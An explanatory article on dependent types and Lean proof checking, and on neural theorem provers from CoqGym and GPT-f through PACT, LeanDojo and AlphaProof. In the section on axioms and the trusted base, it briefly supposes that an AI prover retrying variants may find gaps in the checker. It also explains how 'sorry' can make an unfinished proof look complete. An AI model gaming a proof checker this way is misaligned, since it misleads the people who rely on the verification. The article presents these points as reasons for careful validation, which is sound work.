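# Neural Systems That Output Formal Proofs: Dependent Type Theory and Verifiable Deep Learning

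## Dependent types, proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. *Proof assistants*, the software for writing and checking these proofs, date back to the late 1960s. Mathematicians have used them to confirm difficult theorems, and engineers have used them to prove that software does what it should. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the software verified this way.

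More recently, researchers have begun training neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and image classifiers, to write formal proofs. A network can produce a wrong answer that reads like a right one. If it has to provide a formal proof along with the answer, a small separate program can check the proof without relying on the network.

The idea relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding out by hand whether 8051 is prime takes a while, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can show that it isn't with one multiplication. The factors are a *certificate*, meaning data that lets a simple check confirm a result. A formal proof is also a certificate. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, and some proofs have taken people centuries to find, but a program can check a finished proof mechanically by confirming that each step follows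 a rule. An unreliable author is therefore tolerable as long as the checker is reliable, because the checker rejects failed attempts and they waste only computing time.

Proofs are attractive for software because they cover every input, while tests cover only a sample, as Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The obstacle has been the labour of writing them. Tan reports that in published projects the proof is often three to ten times as long as the code. Kleppmann expects AI to remove that obstacle and make formal verification, now a fringe pursuit, an ordinary part of engineering.

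Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda are proof assistants based on dependent type theory, in which programs and proofs are the same sort of object.

### Types that mention values

Most programming languages sort data into types such as numbers, text and lists of numbers, and many of them reject a program that multiplies a number by a name. A *dependent type* goes further and mentions a particular value. The usual first example, which *Functional Programming in Lean*, a textbook from the Lean project, also uses, is a list whose type includes its length:

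```lean
inductive Vec (A : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | nil : Vec A 0
  | cons {n : Nat} (head : A) (tail : Vec A n) : Vec A (n + 1)
```

`Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `A` is the type of the entries. The two ways to build such a list are `nil`, the empty list of length 0, and `cons`, which puts one entry in front of a list of length n to make a list of length n + 1. A list of three names has the type `Vec String 3`. Supplying `nil` where a `Vec String 3` is expected is a type error, like supplying a number in place of text, and Lean reports it before the program runs.

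Pairing the elements of two lists shows how this is useful in practice. If Lean's function for ordinary lists is given five mountain heights and three others, it returns three pairs and drops the remaining two heights. F# stops the program with an error instead. The textbook's version for lists with a length in the type requires both arguments to have the same length n, so a mismatch cannot arise while the program runs.

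A *dependent function type* lets the type of the result vary with the value of the argument. This function makes n copies of an entry x:

```lean
def copies {A : Type} (x : A) : (n : Nat) → Vec A n
  | 0     => .nil
  | n + 1 => .cons x (copies x n)
```

For n = 4 the result has type `Vec A 4`, and for n = 9 it has type `Vec A 9`. A programmer who mistakenly inserted x twice at each step would get a type error, but with ordinary lists the same mistake would pass the type checker and produce a list of the wrong length. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, another Lean tutorial, gives the general definition. If `B` is a family of types, with one type `B a` for each `a` in `A`, then `(a : A) → B a` is the type of functions that send each `a` to an element of `B a`. The ordinary function type `A → B` is the case in which `B` does not depend on `a`.

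A *dependent pair* holds a value together with a second component whose type depends on that value. A program that reads names from a file cannot state in advance how many it will find, but it can return the number along with a list of exactly that length:

```lean
def found : (n : Nat) × Vec String n :=
  ⟨2, .cons "Ada" (.cons "Alan" .nil)⟩
```

With 3 in place of 2, Lean rejects the pair.

There are also *equality types*. For any numbers x and y, `x = y` is itself a type. According to Lean's reference manual it has a single constructor, `Eq.refl`, which applies only where both sides are the same. So the type `2 + 2 = 4` has an element and the type `2 + 2 = 5` has none:

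```lean
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

`rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. An element of the equality type `x = y` is data that one part of a program can pass to another as evidence that the two are equal, whereas the test `x == y` of ordinary programming runs and returns true or false. McNinch (2025), in *Proof assistants, dependent types, and modeling…?*, writes a function that adds two lists entry by entry and takes a proof that their lengths are equal as its third argument. Applied to `[1,2,3]`, `[1,2,4]` and `rfl`, it returns `[2,4,7]`. If the second list has a fourth entry, the call fails type checking because `rfl` does not prove that 3 = 4.

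### Propositions as types

Under *propositions as types*, also called the Curry–Howard correspondence after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, a statement is a type, a proof of it is a program of that type, and a false statement is a type with no elements. For example, an element of the type `2 + 2 = 4` is a proof that two and two make four.

| Statement | Type | What a proof consists of |
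|---|---|---|
| A and B | pairs | a proof of A together with a proof of B |
| A implies B | functions `A → B` | a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| for every n, P(n) | dependent functions | a program that turns any n into a proof of P(n) |
| there is an n with P(n) | dependent pairs | a number n together with a proof of P(n) |
| not A | functions `A → False` | a program that would turn a proof of A into an element of the empty type |

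Two small proofs in Lean, where `Prop` is the type of statements:

```lean
example (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

example : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first example is a function that takes a pair of proofs and swaps them. The second proves that 8051 is not prime by giving its factors, 83 and 97, and `by decide` has Lean do the arithmetic. The finished proof does not record how anyone found the factors.

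### Joining two lists and looking up an entry

Suppose a program joins a list of length m to a list of length n. The type can require a result of length m + n:

```lean
def join {A : Type} : (m n : Nat) → Vec A m → Vec A n → Vec A (m + n)
  | 0,     n, .nil,       ys => ys
  | m + 1, n, .cons x xs, ys => .cons x (join m n xs ys)
```

Joining an empty list to `ys` gives `ys`. To join a nonempty list, the function sets aside the first entry, joins the rest to `ys`, and puts the entry back in front. This method is correct, but Lean rejects it because m is 0 in the first case, so the type requires a list of length 0 + n, while `ys` has length n.

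The reason lies in how Lean calculates. Two equations define addition, and they work on the second number:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

Lean reduces n + 0 to n by the first equation, whatever n is. Reducing 0 + n depends on whether n is 0 or one more than another number, so Lean cannot do it while n is a variable. In the textbook's terms, n + 0 and n are *definitionally* equal because the type checker can convert one into the other without being given a proof. The expressions 0 + n and n are only *propositionally* equal, which means the equation is true but someone has to supply a proof. Lean's textbook describes this as a division of labour. A computer cannot in general determine whether two expressions are propositionally equal, but it can verify a proof that they are.

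Here are both facts in Lean:

```lean
theorem addZero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl

theorem zeroAdd : (n : Nat) → 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg (· + 1) (zeroAdd n)
```

`zeroAdd` is a program that takes a natural number k and returns a proof that 0 + k = k. For 0 it returns `rfl`, because 0 + 0 computes to 0. For n + 1 it calls itself on n to get a proof of 0 + n = n. Then `congrArg (· + 1)` adds one to both sides, giving (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. By the second equation for addition, 0 + (n + 1) computes to (0 + n) + 1, so this also proves 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. The program is a proof by induction, in which the line for 0 is the base case and the recursive call supplies the induction hypothesis.

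The other case of `join` needs a similar lemma, (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1, and the same kind of recursion proves it. With both in place Lean accepts the program:

```lean
theorem succAdd (m : Nat) : (n : Nat) → (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg (· + 1) (succAdd m n)

def join {A : Type} : (m n : Nat) → Vec A m → Vec A n → Vec A (m + n)
  | 0,     n, .nil,       ys => (zeroAdd n).symm ▸ ys
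  | m + 1, n, .cons x xs, ys => (succAdd m n).symm ▸ .cons x (join m n xs ys)
```

The triangle uses an equation to replace one side by the other inside a type, and `.symm` turns the equation round.

Declaring the length of the result as n + m would have made both lemmas unnecessary, because both cases then hold by computation. One drawback of the method is that two ways of writing the same fact can require such different amounts of work. According to Lean's textbook, once a type mentions a function, that function's inner workings become part of its interface, and replacing it with an equivalent one can break programs elsewhere. Type checking can also become slow, and the error messages hard to follow. Every new property of this kind also needs its own datatype with its own library, according to a related passage in the textbook.

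Looking up an entry is less trouble. Lean has a type `Fin n`, whose elements are natural numbers i that come with a proof of i < n:

```lean
def lookup {A : Type} {n : Nat} : Vec A n → Fin n → A
  | .cons x _,  ⟨0, _⟩     => x
  | .cons _ xs, ⟨i + 1, h⟩ => lookup xs ⟨i, Nat.lt_of_succ_lt_succ h⟩
```

There is no line for the empty list because an index into it would have to be a natural number below 0, and there are none. Reading past the end of an array has long caused security holes in C programs. Here, a programmer can't write the call without proving that the index is in range.

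The types still leave much of a function's behavior unspecified. A version of `join` that returned the entries in reverse order would have the same type. Anyone who cares about the order has to state it as a separate theorem. For example, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, proves in a few lines that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order.

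### From tactic to kernel

Few authors write long proofs directly as programs. They use *tactics*, commands that reduce a goal to simpler goals:

```lean
theorem zeroAdd' (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg (· + 1) ih
```

The initial goal is 0 + n = n. The tactic `induction` replaces it with two goals, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and provides the assumption `ih`, that 0 + k = k, for the second. `rfl` closes the first goal, and `exact` closes the second by supplying a term. De Moura compares the procedure to a game, with the goals as the board and the tactics as moves.

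What Lean stores at the end is a *proof term*, a fully explicit program. Lean's reference manual describes how it gets there. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. The *elaborator* then expands abbreviations, runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit, and produces a term in a much smaller core language. This core language has no pattern matching and no free recursion. It has *recursors*, one for each inductive type, and the recursor for the natural numbers is the principle of induction. For the theorem just given, the term looks roughly like this:

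```lean
fun n => Nat.rec (motive := fun k => 0 + k = k)
  rfl
  (fun k ih => congrArg (· + 1) ih)
  n
```

`Nat.rec` takes the property to prove, a proof for 0, a function that turns a proof for k into a proof for k + 1, and the number n.

The restriction to recursors helps keep the logic consistent. If programs could call themselves without limit, `theorem bad : False := bad` would type-check as a proof of a contradiction, even though it never returns a value. Functions that use only recursors always terminate, so the elaborator cannot translate `bad` into recursors and reports an error.

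The *kernel* receives the statement and the term, computes the term's type, and compares that type with the statement. One of its central rules is that if `f` has type `(x : A) → B x` and `a` has type `A`, then `f a` has type `B a`. Another rule makes types interchangeable if they reduce to the same thing, which is why `rfl` proves `2 + 2 = 4`. If the types match, Lean adds the theorem to its store of results.

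A faulty tactic can therefore waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel still has to check the term that the tactic built. Lean's manual makes this point, and Rocq's manual calls the design the de Bruijn criterion. This design keeps the part that users must trust small and separate, and allows the rest to be arbitrarily complicated. A neural network fits into it without any change, because the kernel checks the resulting term just as it would for any other untrusted tactic.

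Explicit proof terms also let other people write their own checkers. Lean's reference kernel is written in C++, and alternatives exist in Rust and in Lean. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that his checker runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the C++ kernel and can process all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. Mathlib holds more than 270,000 theorems by de Moura's count.

### Axioms, "sorry" and the trusted base

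A proof may also use *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The law of excluded middle follows from these axioms.

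A further axiom exists for convenience. The author of a long proof often wants to fix the outline before the details, and writes the placeholder `sorry` for every missing part. Lean accepts the file with a warning. Internally `sorry` appeals to an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything at all, as Lean's manual notes:

```lean
theorem nonsense : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
#print axioms nonsense
-- 'nonsense' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
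```

A Lean proof can look complete but rely on a lemma that contains a `sorry`, and the editor still shows tick marks beside the theorem. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms used by everything the theorem depends on, so Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends running it and confirming that only the three standard axioms appear. If the list also contains `Lean.trustCompiler`, part of the proof consists of running compiled code, and a reader has to trust the compiler as well as the much smaller kernel.

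The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean. The guide describes a strict procedure in which a tool builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Even then, a reader relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel (kernels have had bugs), the tool and its isolation, and the statement. In *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, Naskrecki describes the engineering goal as concentrating trust in code and rules small enough to inspect.

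The guide distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This seems right even for a model that nobody built to cheat, because a system that tries variants until the checker accepts one is also good at finding gaps in the checker.

A theorem's statement is the part of the trusted base that no kernel can verify. The kernel checks a term against the formula in the file, but people have to judge whether the formula expresses what they meant and whether it matters. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, but this correct theorem is of no interest.

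### From Automath to Lean

The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began the Automath project in Eindhoven in 1967. Automath stored proofs as terms of a typed language and checked them by checking their types. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to verify all of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis. Around the same time, the logician Per Martin-Löf developed a dependent type theory as a foundation for constructive mathematics. His 1971 version had a type of all types, including itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Lean avoids this problem with an infinite hierarchy in which `Type` is an element of `Type 1`, `Type 1` is an element of `Type 2`, and so on. Agda's type theory descends from Martin-Löf's.

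In France in the 1980s, Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet introduced the Calculus of Constructions, which Coquand and Christine Paulin-Mohring extended with inductive types such as `Nat` and `Vec`. The result became the core language of Coq, now called Rocq. Lean uses a variant of the same calculus. According to Lean's manual, De Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 and released version 0.1 in June 2014. A nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has been responsible for its development since 2023.

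Some proof assistants do not have dependent types. Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge in the 1980s, has *simple types* in its most widely used logic. A simple type can mention other types, as in "list of numbers", but not values, so a list of length n is an ordinary list plus a separate theorem about its length. Isabelle's kernel treats a theorem as a protected kind of data that only the kernel's own inference rules can create. It enforces each step as it happens, so it does not need a stored proof term. Naskrecki notes that neither this design nor one that checks proof terms is automatically sound, because a wrong inference rule makes the first unsound and a wrong term checker does the same to the second.

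Dafny gives routine proof work to an automatic solver. A programmer writes fairly ordinary code and adds conditions that must hold before and after each function runs. Dafny translates the code and conditions into logical formulas and passes them to the solver, which often settles them without a proof from the programmer. The solver and the translator are both large programs that become part of the trusted base. According to Tan, more automation makes proofs faster to write but narrows what they can express.

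### Two meanings of "verifiable deep learning"

People use the phrase "verifiable deep learning" for two quite different claims.

A network receives a statement S and returns a term t, and a kernel checks that t has type S. If it does, t is a proof of S, whoever or whatever wrote it. The check doesn't depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it works even if there are a trillion of them or a company keeps them secret. The guarantee covers only S. The network's next answer needs its own proof, and an answer that nobody can state formally, such as a piece of medical advice, can't be checked this way.

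The other claim is about the network's own behaviour. Here the network appears inside the theorem, as a function N from inputs to outputs. A typical statement about an image classifier, in mathematical notation, is

∀ x, ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → label(N(x)) = label(N(x₀)).

A network N is robust around an image x₀ if it gives every image within distance ε of x₀ the same label as x₀. To state this formally, someone has to define N, including its weights and arithmetic, and the proof has to deal with all of them. The size of the network therefore matters a great deal, although it doesn't matter for checking outputs. Types can help in limited ways, for instance by recording the shape of each array of numbers as `Vec` records a length, but a network whose shapes all match can still behave badly. Many properties that people want a network to have, such as honesty, have no formal statement.

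The two claims can overlap. A network can output a proof of a theorem about another network's behaviour. One can also build a system that discards every output without a valid proof, and prove that the whole system releases only proved statements. That theorem is about the filter, though, and would hold even if the network produced random text.

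## Proofs as training data: language models for Lean, 2019 to 2023

At each step of a tactic proof, the author chooses a tactic for the current goal. The file records the tactic, and Lean can recompute the goal. A library such as Mathlib therefore yields many pairs of goals and tactics, which researchers can use to train a network to predict the tactic from the goal, a task they call *tactic prediction*.

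Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, collected about 128,000 such pairs from Lean's core library and Mathlib, a small number for a network with hundreds of millions of weights. They got millions more examples from the proof terms that Lean builds for its kernel. With these extra examples, their system proved 48 per cent of the theorems in a test set, up from 32 per cent.

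### Why a prover has to search

Suppose a model chooses a correct tactic 90 per cent of the time and a proof needs 20 tactics. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole proof right in one pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. For 50 tactics it is about half a per cent.

A prover can do better because it can undo a step. It repeats this loop:

1. Read the current goal and its hypotheses as text.
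2. Have the model propose several tactics, each with a probability.
3. Run every proposed tactic in the proof assistant.
4. Discard the tactics that cause an error and keep the new proof states that the others produce.
5. Choose the most promising state among all those kept so far and return to step 1.

The loop ends when some state has no goals left, which means the proof is complete, or when time runs out. Choosing the highest-scoring state each time is called *best-first search*.

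If the model had two independent tries at every step and needed only one to be right, its accuracy per step would rise to 99 per cent, and a 20-step proof would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. Real searches gain less because two proposals from the same model tend to share the same mistake, and a tactic can run without error but still leave a goal that is harder or unprovable. With 16 usable tactics at every state, there are also 65,536 states after four steps, so good ranking matters as much as good proposals.

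### From a fixed grammar to free text

An early system of this kind worked in Coq, now called Rocq. In *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, Yang and Deng (2019) introduced CoqGym, a collection of 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 software projects. They split the data by project, so that no test proof came from a project the model had trained on.

Their model, ASTactic, builds each tactic by following a grammar. It picks a tactic such as `apply` or `rewrite`, then fills in the arguments from the available hypotheses and lemmas. At test time it proposes 20 tactics per step and searches depth-first, following one branch as far as it will go before backing up. It proved 12.2 per cent of the 13,137 test theorems, while the best of Coq's simple built-in tactics proved 4.9 per cent. A *hammer*, which translates a goal into a simpler logic and passes it to conventional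 automatic provers, proved 24.8 per cent. The network and the hammer together proved 30.0 per cent, so the network was finding useful steps that the hammer could not. The proofs ASTactic found averaged 6.0 steps, against 12.5 for the human proofs in the test set.

The grammar allowed the model to write only names as arguments, but some proofs need an expression that appears nowhere in the goal. For instance, to prove that some real number x satisfies x + 3 = 0, one has to supply −3.

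In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) introduced GPT-f, which generates proof steps without a grammar. A *language model*, a network trained to continue text one fragment at a time, writes the next proof step as ordinary text. They chose Metamath, a proof system based on set theory instead of type theory, because it has a single rule, which is to apply an earlier theorem after substituting expressions for its variables. Even a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 shows why free text helps. One step uses the theorem that A = B and B = C together give A = C. Matching the theorem against the goal determines A and C, but the prover has to supply B, which is 4 + 1 in the library's proof.

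Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f on about 38,000 proofs containing three million steps. In its proof search, they first scored each open goal by summing the log probabilities of the steps leading to it. Since each step lowers the total, this score favours goals near the start. They later trained the model on goals from its own earlier searches to estimate whether a goal was provable, and ranked goals by that estimate instead.

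The final system proved 56.22 per cent of its test theorems, against 21.16 per cent for the best earlier Metamath prover. Some of that success came from computing time, since on a separate validation set the same model proved 42.9 per cent with two attempts per theorem and 56.5 per cent with 32. Training on ordinary text first also helped. A model with 700 million weights proved 31.6 per cent of the validation theorems when it started from scratch, 39.6 per cent after training on web pages, and 42.6 per cent after further training on mathematical papers, questions and code.

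### Cutting proof terms into exercises

Han, Polu and three other researchers brought this approach to Lean. Lean's tactics do much more work per step than Metamath's rule, so proofs are shorter but provide fewer training examples. However, the proof term still records the work each tactic does.

Han and colleagues illustrate their method with a theorem about integers: if a ≠ b, then a − b ≠ 0. Its proof has three tactics and so gives three training pairs. The term behind it, slightly simplified and in current Lean syntax, is:

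```lean
fun (a b : Int) (h : a ≠ b) (hab : a - b = 0) =>
  h (Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab)
```

Any part of this term can be cut out. Replacing the expression in brackets with a gap leaves `h _`, and Lean can work out what belongs there:

```lean
a b : Int
h : a ≠ b
hab : a - b = 0
⊢ a = b
```

This is a goal like those that tactics work on, and the missing piece is a proof of it. The researchers' program visits every part of every proof term and records the goal, the missing piece, the rest of the term, and the lemmas and hypotheses that the piece uses. A four-tactic proof of Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, yields dozens of such records. From them the researchers made nine prediction tasks:

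| Task | Input | Output | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next lemma | the goal | the lemma to apply | 2.5 million |
| Proof term | the goal | the missing piece | 2.9 million |
| Skip-proof | the term with its gap | the missing piece | 1.7 million |
| Type prediction | the term with its gap | the type of the missing piece | 1.7 million |
| Premise classification | the goal and one lemma | whether the piece uses the lemma | 9.3 million |
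| Local context | the goal and its hypotheses | the hypotheses that the piece uses | 2.0 million |
| Goal elaboration | the goal as displayed | the goal with all implicit details | 346,000 |
| Term elaboration | the term as displayed | the term with all implicit details | 1.0 million |
| Theorem naming | a theorem's statement | its name in the library | 32,000 |

That comes to about 21 million examples, more than 160 times the number of human tactic steps, and none required a new proof. In the example above, the answer to the next-lemma task is `Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero`, and the answer to the local-context task includes `hab` but not `h`.

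The model had 837 million weights. It trained first on general text from the web and then on WebMath, the mathematical collection that Polu and Sutskever had put together. In the last stage, the researchers trained it on a shuffled mix of the human tactic steps and the nine tasks. A keyword in each example marked its task. They call the method *proof artifact co-training*, or PACT.

### With and without the extra data

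The researchers set aside 3,071 theorems for testing. They placed the prover at each theorem's position in the library, so it could not use later results that might depend on that theorem. The best-first search had 600 seconds per theorem and 5 seconds per tactic, could expand at most 512 states, and stopped adding states once the queue held more than 16.

| Training after WebMath | Theorems proved |
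|---|---|
| Human tactic steps only | 32.2% |
| The nine tasks, followed by tactic steps | 44.0% |
| Tactic steps mixed with next lemma and proof term | 40.0% |
| Tactic steps mixed with the other seven tasks | 46.0% |
| Tactic steps mixed with all nine tasks | 48.4% |

A conventional search with a fixed list of tactics proved 9.9 per cent.

The next-lemma and proof-term tasks look most like writing a tactic, yet they helped less than the other seven. A likely reason is *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. With tactic steps alone, the model's performance on validation data peaked after one billion fragments of text. With the full mix, it kept improving until 71 billion. To test whether the extra tasks only delayed overfitting, the researchers tried dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training.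 Dropout raised the result only to 33.6 per cent, so the model evidently learned something useful from the proof terms. A model with only 121 million weights, trained on the full mix, proved 35.1 per cent, more than the large model did without the extra tasks.

The 48.4 per cent score warrants more caution than the 16-point gain because some of the pretraining text came from the web, where Mathlib is public. The researchers searched for the names of the test theorems and found 595, some with proofs. Leaving out those theorems and 160 others that they could not check lowered the score by one point, to 47.4 per cent. On the 544 test theorems added to the libraries after the collection of WebMath, the model scored 43.3 per cent. All the models in the table started from the same pretraining, so leaked proofs are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

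The researchers also ran a harder test on the 2,807 theorems that contributors added to Mathlib in the five weeks after the data was extracted, many of which involved new definitions. The model proved 37.1 per cent of them. The fixed list of tactics proved 21.8 per cent, more than double its earlier score, because many of the theorems were routine facts about those definitions.

More than a third of the proofs the models found were shorter than the human versions, and Mathlib accepted 19 changes that credited the system as co-author. The model proved in one line that the norm of g is at most 0 exactly when g = 0, using the expression `@norm_eq_zero α _ g`, which does not appear in its training data.

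### Retrieving lemmas

A model can write `norm_eq_zero` only if it has learned that the lemma exists. Mathlib has too many lemmas to list in the input, so earlier provers relied on names they had memorised. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) added a search of the library. Its example is the theorem that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. The proof needs `mod_self`, a lemma in a different file, which states that dividing n by n leaves remainder 0.

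LeanDojo is a set of tools for extracting data from Lean and running tactics in it. The researchers used it to collect 98,734 theorems, along with 130,262 *premises*, the lemmas and definitions that proofs can refer to. Their prover, ReProver, has two networks. A retriever f turns the proof state s and every premise p into lists of numbers, or vectors, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

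sim(s, p) = f(s) · f(p) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖)

Training pushes this value towards 1 for premises that the human author used at that step and towards 0 for others. The prover attaches the 100 highest-scoring premises to the goal, cuts the text off at a length limit, and gives it to a second network, which writes the tactic.

Two refinements improved the retriever. The first limited the search to premises the proof could use, which are those earlier in its file or in imported files. This reduced the candidates from 130,262 to about 33,000 on average. The second took some of the wrong premises used in training from the same file as the right one, because the early retriever tended to confuse the right premise with its neighbours.

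Yang and colleagues suspected that earlier results relied heavily on memorisation. Mathlib often lists similar theorems one after another. In its file on quaternions, for example, two neighbouring lemmas have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`, and a random split of the library can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses.

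| System | Random division | Division with new premises |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
| The same without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 with search | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Fixed heuristic (`tidy`) | 23.8% | 5.3% |

Retrieval adds three or four points in each column, while requiring new premises roughly halves the success rate. How researchers divide the library can therefore affect a score far more than the improvement they want to measure. These percentages also can't be compared with the 48.4 per cent for PACT, which used different test theorems and an older version of Mathlib. ReProver's practical advantage was that it trained in five days on a single graphics processor and that anyone could download the code, data and model.

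The team also found that lean-gym, the program earlier researchers had used to connect their models to Lean, looked up some names incorrectly and rejected 21.1 per cent of correct human proofs. LeanDojo reduced this to 1.4 per cent. Such errors make a prover look worse than it is. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that a later interface, Lean REPL, accepted some invalid proofs, which is a more serious error. They export every proof their system finds as ordinary Lean code and check it again.

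### How far later work has removed the obstacles

The shortage of formal proofs has eased most. Han and colleagues cited an estimate that each megabyte of formal mathematics takes 2.5 person-years of work, and they warned that any prover would eventually exhaust a fixed set of theorems. Mathlib had about 46,000 lemmas when they wrote, less than a fifth of what it holds today. Kripner and Straka also list large collections of statements that other models translated from ordinary mathematics. These translations vary in quality, but even those without proofs are useful, because a prover can attempt them and train on the proofs that the checker accepts. Reinforcement learning systems such as AlphaProof are based on this method.

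A model that writes tactics as text can express any of the unlimited possible steps, but it still wastes many of its proposals. In typical runs of NanoProof, duplicate proposals left fewer tactics to try at 32 per cent of states, and 18 per cent of the otherwise valid tactics led back to an earlier goal.

Many recent provers write a whole proof at once and have Lean check it at the end. ReProver solved 26.5 per cent of the test half of MiniF2F, a set of 488 competition and undergraduate problems. Kripner and Straka list MiniF2F scores of 88.1 per cent for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6 per cent for Seed-Prover. These scores are consistent with the calculation about 20-step proofs, because even at 90 per cent accuracy per step, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. For a 100-step proof the figure is below 0.1 per cent, so long proofs need higher accuracy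 or feedback along the way.

General-purpose models now use that feedback to repair their work. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write and prove the core of a processor simulator in Rocq. Whenever Rocq rejected a proof, their program returned the error and the remaining goal to the model. The model finished 1,859 lines within 30 minutes. ASTactic's proofs averaged six steps, while the largest machine-written Lean proofs of 2026 are millions of lines long.

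Choosing lemmas is only partly solved. LeanDojo's ten best matches contained 38.4 per cent of the premises used in the human-written proofs on the random split, and 27.6 per cent on the harder one. *Lean Copilot* (2024) made the retriever available to people writing proofs. The paper points out that a program can test a tactic by running it but cannot test whether a lemma is useful, since the same lemma may help in one tactic and fail in another. The tool therefore shows each suggestion with its type and documentation and lets the user decide.

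Test theorems that resemble training theorems remain a problem, and the extent of the overlap has become harder to measure. Han and colleagues could search their own pretraining data for leaked proofs. Kripner and Straka note that many of the strongest open provers build on language models whose training data is secret, so outsiders cannot search it. A memorised proof is still valid, but a benchmark score that depends on memorised proofs poorly predicts success on new theorems.

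Libraries also keep changing. By August 2023, the extraction tool from the PACT project and lean-gym no longer worked with current Mathlib, and Lean 4 cannot read Lean 3 files without conversion. When Han and colleagues asked their model to name a theorem about `ordnode`, a structure added after its training, all its leading guesses began with the older name `ordinal`. Retrieval helps because adding a new lemma to the index requires only computing its vector. But the tactic-writing network still has to be retrained on newly extracted data to learn changes in commands and syntax.

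## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning with a proof checker as judge

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes Lean proofs, had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Unlike earlier provers, which learned mostly from proofs written by people, AlphaProof learned mostly from its own. It tried to prove millions of statements, Lean checked the results, and training made the steps of successful proofs more probable. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from worked examples.

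### Statements without proofs

This kind of training needs statements to attempt but no proofs. Far more mathematics problems exist in ordinary language than in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate them into Lean, a task called *autoformalization*. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the process started with about one million problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the later research paper, reports that it produced 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 versions of each problem.

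Some translations are bound to be wrong. For example, a translator might turn "subtracting one and then adding one changes nothing" into a statement about natural numbers. In Lean, 0 − 1 is 0 for natural numbers because the type has no negatives, so the statement fails at n = 0. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and here a disproof exists:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n - 1 + 1 = n :=
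  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

Lean checks disproofs the same way it checks proofs, so AlphaProof can still train on a badly translated problem. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the project, makes this point in an interview for *DeepMind's latest* (2025). AlphaProof learns little from a translation that is too easy, but it doesn't learn anything false. A translation needs to be accurate only when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

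### Proof search as a game

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats a proof as a similar game in which the moves are tactics. Its network, which has a few billion weights, proposes tactics for the current goal and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

Like the earlier provers, AlphaProof proposes tactics and tests them in Lean, but it chooses where to search next differently. Kripner and Straka, whose NanoProof closely follows AlphaProof's search, describe how this works. Each round starts at the theorem and follows promising tactics down to a state the search has not yet expanded. After trying tactics there, the search uses the network's estimates for the new states to update the estimates for all the states above them.

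AlphaZero's rule for selection, which this search adapts, picks the move a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of trying the move so far, P is the probability the network assigns to it, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The search tries moves with high P early, but the bonus shrinks with every visit, so if a move keeps giving poor results, the search turns to others.

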